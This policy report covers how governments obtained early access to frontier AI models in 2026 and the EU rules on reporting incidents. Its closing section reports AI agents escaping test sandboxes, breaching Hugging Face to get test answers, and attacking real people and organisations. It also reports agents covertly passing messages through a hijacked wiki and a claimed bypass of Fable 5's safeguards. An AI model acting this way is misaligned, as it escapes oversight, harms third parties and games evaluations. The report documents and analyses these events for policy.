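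### What a government could do without access

AISI's results gave other governments reason to start with their weakest systems, such as those of small hospitals and town councils. Like the Five Eyes agencies later, AISI recommended security basics such as regular updates and strict access controls. These don't require access to Mythos. The British government sent business leaders an open letter two days after AISI published, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Any other government could have sent a similar one. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that by 16 April, Germany's banking association was discussing the risks with its members' security experts, the finance ministry and other authorities.

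Governments could also estimate how soon other models would have similar capabilities. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would take "something like six months", or until about October, to match the best models at finding flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

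Preparing for a large number of software updates was probably the most useful step. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Because Apple, Google and Microsoft sell their products worldwide, their repairs would also protect ministries that had never heard from Anthropic, if somebody installed them. In the Brazilian example, hospitals would have received Microsoft's repairs, but their Dutch records system would not have benefited unless someone with access had examined its code.

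A government without access could not run the model on its own software, learn which flaws were still unpatched, or test how the model performed against a closely monitored network. The BSI could not do any of these things through its talks with the developers.

The public announcement was much more useful as a warning because Anthropic held the model back. Governments had roughly two months before the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, in June. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale on 7 April, most governments would have had only the two weeks since the leak.

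### ENISA's wait

The European Commission planned to send officials to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for EU access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU agency with access to Mythos, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

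Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the model, but the two still had to agree on how the agency would use it securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

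*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US order cut ENISA off. Some early members of Glasswing, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. But ENISA was still negotiating its terms in early June, so it may have been promised access without yet having it.

Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the US government later lifted the restrictions and that Anthropic and the EU kept negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

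By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which had better hacking and biology skills, on 1 September, but ENISA was not among the verified organisations given access. ENISA could still use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in European software, but it had started late. If Stamos's estimate was right, the agency had about a month left before attackers could download a model equally good at finding those flaws.

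### Why Europe came late

The Decoder blames the lack of a European body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. AISI had £100 million in public funding and had tested at least 16 models by April. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but some key leadership posts were still vacant in autumn 2025. Its pay was too rigid to attract many people from industry, and hiring took so long that candidates accepted other jobs.

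This helps to explain why AISI received the model early. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reports that Anthropic worked with AISI and the US government again before the June launch to test the new models' safeguards. The same explanation is weaker for the EU's exclusion, because an agency does not need a large AI laboratory to receive a briefing. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI was already discussing access to its own hacking-capable model with the Commission in May. ENISA also received OpenAI's latest models before it received Mythos 5.

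CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* names European regulation and American distrust of allies as further causes. The AI Act may have made Anthropic cautious about Europe, although CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether the Act already applied to Mythos. But Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI offered access under the same law. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, but its offer shows that European rules did not prevent sharing.

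American policy mattered more later in the year. In late April The Next Web, citing an unnamed official in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to enlarge the programme from about 50 organisations to 120. The official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies, including the NSA. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, after what it said were several weeks of close work with its partners and the US government. This suggests that Washington had at least an informal say in who joined, and the June order then gave it a direct one. However, the objection became public three weeks after Anthropic had chosen its first partners, so it does not explain their selection unless officials had raised it privately before the launch.

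Anthropic also had good security reasons to insist on strict terms for ENISA's access. The Next Web reported that a small group of unauthorised users from a private online forum got into Mythos on launch day. Negotiating the terms probably took up much of the summer. But a conversation like the one with the BSI is far less risky than giving an agency access to the model, so security does not explain why the other agencies heard so little in April.

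Anthropic's own choice best explains why the EU was left out in April. The company decided which organisations could use the model and which governments to brief, and there is no public sign that anybody forced it to exclude the EU. The American order and the talks over terms better explain the delay between June and September.

### The objection to a company's choice, and the case for a small circle

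Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. He wanted governments or independent third parties to be able to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who helped shape the Code of Practice, objected to private control over models with such wide effects and called for agreed disclosure rules and oversight, The Decoder reports.

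Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, raised a more commercial objection on 21 April, arguing that all relevant institutions should have access to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A bank that can use Mythos to search its own systems for flaws has an advantage over one that cannot. JPMorgan Chase had access. No EU-based organisation did, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc's cybersecurity*.

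There is still a good case for starting with a few recipients. Each additional user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse, and until a flaw is repaired, anyone who learns of it can attack every system that has it. The best first recipients are therefore the organisations that can repair the most widely used software. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. It also argued that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not finding them. Giving the model to many more organisations at once might have lengthened the list of unrepaired flaws without speeding up the repairs.

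OpenAI instead released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders, to thousands of vetted users on 23 April. A wider release protects organisations that a narrower one leaves out. But according to The Next Web, the model was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, so OpenAI took a smaller risk with each user.

There are strong reasons to share the model itself and the details of unrepaired flaws with only a small group. The reasons for restricting briefings are much weaker, because a government can prepare for a wave of updates without knowing how to carry out any of the attacks. Anthropic could have briefed the other European agencies in April much as it had briefed the BSI, without giving any of them the model.

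## The United States' claim to see new models before its allies

In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided which governments to tell about Mythos Preview. Over the next six months, the White House took over much of that decision. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their models to federal agencies first. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

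### The order of 2 June

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary system of early access. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough on the benchmark to count as "covered frontier models".

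A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. In a staged launch like Project Glasswing, American agencies could therefore have a model a month before Apple or Microsoft. In the Brazilian example, the company plans to release its model in eight weeks, or 56 days. If the company gave the model to the US government on the first day and the government used all 30 days, AISI would start with 26 days left, roughly two weeks later than in the original timetable. Brazil's health ministry would have less than four weeks to prepare, even if AISI found the attack immediately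 and had permission to pass it on.

An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. The White House pulled it on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). With a 90-day window, the company in the example would have had to hand over its model about five weeks before the story begins, or postpone the release.

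The order expressly rules out requiring a licence to release a model. But Arnold & Porter point out that it does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model.

Secrecy makes the benchmark less useful to other countries. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments. Japan's institute could run its own hacking tests and still not know whether the model had crossed the American threshold. The US government receives each model under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so an American agency that found something alarming would probably need the developer's consent before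 telling anyone abroad.

The order also moved some of the testing away from CAISI, AISI's usual partner under the 2024 US–UK memorandum. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, notes that hacking tests were originally part of CAISI's job and that the order creates a parallel track for them. The most important hacking results may now go to the NSA, whose Five Eyes channel leaves out most of the Network.

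### Whether a foreign institute is a "trusted partner"

The order does not define who counts as a partner. Partners receive early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and that phrase does not limit the infrastructure to the United States. AISI could argue that testing a model's safeguards promotes secure innovation. But the rest of the text is about protecting American systems. It describes an "America First cybersecurity effort", and its examples of infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order's drafters do not seem to have had foreign institutes in mind.

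The administration soon began to settle the question case by case. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In practice, the White House decided whether a foreign institute counted as a trusted partner, and the order gave the institute no way to appeal.

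### The June ban on foreign nationals

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It would have needed an American licence even to readmit the AISI testers who had worked on Fable 5's safeguards.

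The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way past the model's safeguards that made it work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the ban was a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says this had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

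*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Anthropic was right, the ban did little to stop attackers, who could use GPT-5.5 for the same work. But the ban also applied to cyber defenders working for America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and so took away a tool they were using.

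American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Allied governments' experts still could not use Mythos 5, although the partners' foreign employees could. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

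In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). By the end of the dispute, the US government therefore had promises of early information about later models. America's allies, which had lost access for nearly three weeks, received no comparable promise.

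The European Commission said within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). At the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders that the ban showed the dangers of relying on American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites his warning as a sign that the administration was damaging trust abroad in American AI.

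On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether he had followed the required process, and what would persuade him to lift the ban (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An allied government that wanted to object beforehand would therefore have had few people in Washington to talk to.

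### How access became an export

American export law covers physical goods and also "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A company exports technology when it sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats the second case, which lawyers call a deemed export, as a shipment to the person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer in San Francisco reads a company's controlled source code, that counts as an export to India.

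The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally require. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used one to control access to a particular AI model.

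Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the second is a strange basis for a rule that applied equally to a Canadian hospital. The firm accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave factual grounds for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis.

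A larger legal problem is whether using a model counts as receiving it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but does not receive the model's weights or code. The department had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

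The department's best reply may be that enough access to a model could amount to a transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, partly because the rules treat ordinary software differently. Sharing a finished program with a foreign colleague in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

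Rozenshtein is somewhat less critical of the government. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face and the model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology. But the weights of a model like Fable 5 never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users. Blocking everyone's access would be justified only if the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

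On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the ban, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. The ban's legal basis looks weak, but the ban achieved its purpose because Anthropic complied on the day it received the letter. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test such a ban in court.

### Whether export law could block a written warning

Lutnick's letter named two models but did not mention test results or reports about them. A later letter could cover those too, and a cautious company might withhold them even without such a letter. The risk depends on what the warning contains.

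A bare warning, such as "A model due next month can break into hospital networks", is probably safe to share. It does not help anyone build or operate a controlled product, so it is hard to see how it could be controlled technology. The same is true of most test scores. If a developer's lawyers advised against sending Brazil that warning, they would be reading the law much more broadly than even the June letter does.

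It is less clear whether the controls cover test methods. If the government treats a model as a controlled product, a description of how testers got the best performance from it could count as information needed to use it, though the government would still have to show that the information was necessary. A list of the tasks and the time allowed would rarely qualify, but special software for drawing out hidden abilities might.

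Sharing working attacks carries the most legal risk. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's dangerous answers might be controlled technology, since they could be information needed to use hacking equipment or software already under export control. A tester's record of a successful attack consists largely of such answers. On this theory, a developer might need a licence to send foreign defenders the exact steps its model used to break into a hospital's records system, unless an exemption applied. A complete set of test logs could also raise the distillation worry, because it might contain thousands of the model's answers.

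These limits could also apply after the information leaves the United States. The June letter covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. If an American company, with permission, sent AISI a controlled record of an attack, AISI might need American approval to forward it from London to Brazil. Treating a warning this way would be unusual, but an institute that works closely with American companies would not want to test whether the rule applies.

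Publishing a warning is legally easier. The regulations exempt widely distributed software, and the Harvard essay connects this exemption with the constitutional protection of free speech. The same reasoning should apply to a warning that a company publishes for everyone. But a working attack, which is the information export law is most likely to restrict, is also the least safe for a developer to publish.

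Export law gives developers no good reason to withhold a short warning, though they may use it as an excuse. Its more serious effect is on foreign institutes' access to models, because without access they have no findings of their own to share.

### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist in line with the Trump administration.

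AISI could have tested Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day, but it would have been a poor substitute for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable's are designed to block certain hacking and biology tasks. A tester would have learned more about those safeguards than about the model's abilities.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The Americans wanted to make sure that their own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.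 A senior official also explained the request to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies".

The same official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI having worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. American agencies may have gone first each time, in which case the policy was older than the reports about it. Otherwise, the White House was presenting a new restriction as an established one.

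The administration made a request rather than giving an order, and it does not appear to have threatened either company publicly. After June it had little need to, because for these companies a request differed little from an order. Anthropic had seen two models come off the market in one evening and had promised to work with the government on future releases. OpenAI had already accepted one request to limit a launch.

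The White House reversed its position within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again show AISI models before release, and The Straits Times described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access. He had reportedly lobbied for the reversal (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

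The reversal was also narrow. The reports concern only Britain and don't show any change for Canada, Japan or the AI Office. It is also unclear from the reports whether American agencies still see each model first. If AISI receives a model two days before release, it technically has pre-release access but too little time for most of its tests.

The new arrangement had its first real trial in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models. There is no clear public evidence on whether AISI tested the models before release, so it is unclear whether the arrangement worked.

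### The case for the home government first

The United States has a serious argument for seeing new models before its allies, even if the administration made it badly. Every government has a special duty to protect its own hospitals, banks and power stations, which need time to fix their weaknesses before attackers have a model that can exploit them. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), Matthew Ferren describes the June order as an attempt to create a window in which defenders have the best tools and attackers do not. If the developer is American, the American government is the natural first recipient.

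This justifies telling the US government early, but not making AISI wait. American and British teams can test a model on the company's servers in the same week, and the British tests take only some of the developer's staff time and computing power away from the American ones. Ferren notes that school districts and water plants struggle to install fixes, so if AISI had to wait until American systems were secure, it might never see a new model.

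The risk of leaks is a better argument, since each new recipient adds to it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, unauthorised access to restricted models reportedly helped drive the administration's change of course in June. But the intruders who got into Mythos in April came from a private online forum, not a foreign institute. The risk justifies strict security, but it is a weak reason to exclude an institute that developers had trusted with their models for two years.

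Some supporters of the American position would also say that early knowledge is a national advantage the United States should keep. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a group of foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Jen Roberts, one of the experts quoted with deBlanc-Knowles, expects the NSA's benchmark to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage over time, in attack as well as defence. If American spies are using a flaw in a foreign network, an ally that finds and repairs the same flaw could ruin the operation.

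This part of the argument depends on allies knowing less, so it can justify a delay that the need to make repairs and prevent leaks cannot. But that delay has no natural end, because American agencies will always want to know more than everyone else, even after they finish repairing a given flaw. The administration did not give this reason in September. If it was the real reason, AISI could have waited for American systems to be secured and still not received the model.

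The United States may well lose more by making its allies wait than the case above assumes, first because AISI may be better at testing models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and wrote that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. If they are right, the September request put AISI, the stronger public tester, behind CAISI.

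Britain compares less favourably once the NSA is included, because the NSA has a great deal of hacking expertise and the June order gives it the leading role in hacking tests. Brundage also gave his view in a social media post, without figures. But a second team is useful even if the first is excellent. Vinh Nguyen, writing alongside Ferren, warns that a model can look unremarkable in an isolated test and become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software. Testers with different tools and habits are more likely to notice this, as the different British and American results for o1 in 2024 suggest.

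The United States also shares many of its weaknesses with its allies. American and British hospitals run some of the same operating systems, and a criminal who breaks into a British supplier may reach its American customers. Suppose that American hospitals also use the Dutch firm's records software from the Brazilian example. The firm's engineers would have to repair it, but under the June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them search their own code with Mythos 5. A policy of protecting American hospitals first would therefore have kept the tool from the engineers best placed to fix those hospitals' software.

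The June order partly addresses this by setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. These repairs, like the Glasswing ones, would protect allies that use the same products. But the allies would have no time to prepare for the repairs, and no help with software that only they use.

The loss of trust may be the most lasting harm. After June, every allied government knew that it could lose access to an American model in an evening, and after September Britain knew that its long cooperation with the developers did not guarantee it early access. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that allies will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning or coordination. Allies could instead buy models elsewhere, build their own or pass laws that force developers to cooperate. These options are slow and expensive,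 so most allies will probably keep using American models for now, but they will have less reason to tell Washington what they find in them.

Allies need to send warnings to the United States as well as receive them. If AISI finds a dangerous ability that the NSA missed, the US government will want to hear about it immediately. It is more likely to hear in time if AISI tests the model in the same weeks as the American agencies. Neither the need for repairs nor the risk of leaks is a good reason to prevent that.

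## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and overlapping reporting laws

The US and UK governments and the developers settled most of the disputes described so far by negotiation. Some laws leave less room for negotiation because they require a developer to report certain events to a particular authority by a deadline. These laws got their first real use in 2026, after a series of accidents in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached the open internet and targeted systems unrelated to the tests.

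An accident like this is also evidence of what a model can do, so a report of it can serve as a capability warning, although it arrives after the event. A government that learns a model has broken into a real company knows more about the danger than it would from a test score.

### The incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two OpenAI models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI (2026) said both were taking an internal hacking test with their usual refusals reduced. They got out of an environment designed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging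 Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI later said that it had shut down the unreleased model, which was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had reached an outside organisation, and it had stopped all such tests.

AISI's accident happened while Anthropic was still investigating. From 25 to 28 July, AISI's agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. They took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that 10 runs targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions and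 GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In the worst case, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack on the project's users. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

AISI later reran the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't safely use the model's belief that it was in a game as a reason not to report an escape.

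A fourth incident happened in the spring but became public only in September. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing. Outside researchers found the wiki before OpenAI mentioned it publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

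### Who heard, and when

On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them about the July breaches before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission would therefore have known about OpenAI's incident by 21 July and Anthropic's by 30 July. The officials gave no exact dates, so it isn't clear how much notice the Commission had.

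Much less is known about other governments. OpenAI's statement mentions outside security advisers, the maker of the software its models had exploited, and the company's own safety committee, but no government. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which does not name the agencies or their countries. Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It had promised the US government in June that it would report security risks, so it may also have told US officials privately.

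AISI is part of the British government, so Britain knew about AISI's incident directly. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the users its agents had approached there, and other affected parties. It is unclear whether AISI told any foreign government, though the people affected could have lived in any country.

OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about the wiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this in September but would not say when the report arrived. The date would help show how long OpenAI waited to report the incident, since its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

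In April, most of Europe learned about Mythos Preview from the news. Three months later, the European Commission was the only authority publicly known to have heard from both companies in advance. This was probably partly because the Commission was about to gain the power to fine AI developers on 2 August, which gave companies good reason to contact it before journalists did.

### What the EU requires

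The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets this threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the notice can arrive months before release. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and need not report dangerous capabilities, such as hacking hospital systems, which it may not know about yet.

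Article 55 covers incidents. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
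- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act has a separate set of deadlines, in Article 73, for "high-risk" systems such as AI in medical devices. For general-purpose models, the deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. They run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
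|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a power failure, probably because other operators can still protect themselves while an attack on infrastructure is spreading. The first report can be incomplete. The company updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

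The Code's 5-day category is broader than the Act's definition, which does not list cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face breach would fit it easily. The wiki incident is harder to classify, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. As The Next Web points out, there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without concrete consequences.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first major amendment to the Act came into force that summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), but it kept the duty to report serious incidents.

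The Commission also wants to hear from people other than the developers. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and hired 38 more staff for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The wiki suggests that the Commission will need such channels, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

### When the EU duties begin

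Most of the Act's duties apply to a model once a company places it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, whether through paid access or a free download. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company can place a model on the market just by using it internally, if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Suppose the Californian company in the Brazilian example is still testing its model eight weeks before release. The duty to report incidents has probably not begun if only the testers use the model, but it probably has if the company also uses it to sort job applications from Germany.

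Internal coding is one of the difficult cases in between. AI companies often let their engineers write code with a new model before anyone outside can use it. A company could argue that this use is merely convenient, because its engineers could write the same code without the model. The Commission could answer that the company now depends on the model to keep its service running. The guidelines do not settle how much dependence makes a use "essential".

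If a model stays in the laboratory until its release, the EU therefore has little before then except the Article 52 notice. By the release, companies that have signed the Code must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and how they tested for them. That report is much closer to a capability warning than an incident report is, but in the Brazilian example it could arrive as late as the eighth week.

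### The AI Office's requests

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July breaches, in a case that could show whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered inadequate and had sent formal requests for information.

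The date of the requests is slightly uncertain. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) described a first round as early as 9 September without naming the recipients, while later reports date the requests to the two companies to October. There may have been two rounds, or the press may have taken a month to learn who received the first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

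By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg. Months after the companies first contacted the Commission, the regulator with the strongest legal powers was still trying to find out, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

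Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

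Scannell has the better argument about OpenAI's prototype. The Act's test is whether a company supplied a model, and OpenAI supplied the prototype to nobody. An accidental escape can do terrible harm without putting the model on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an accidental escape.

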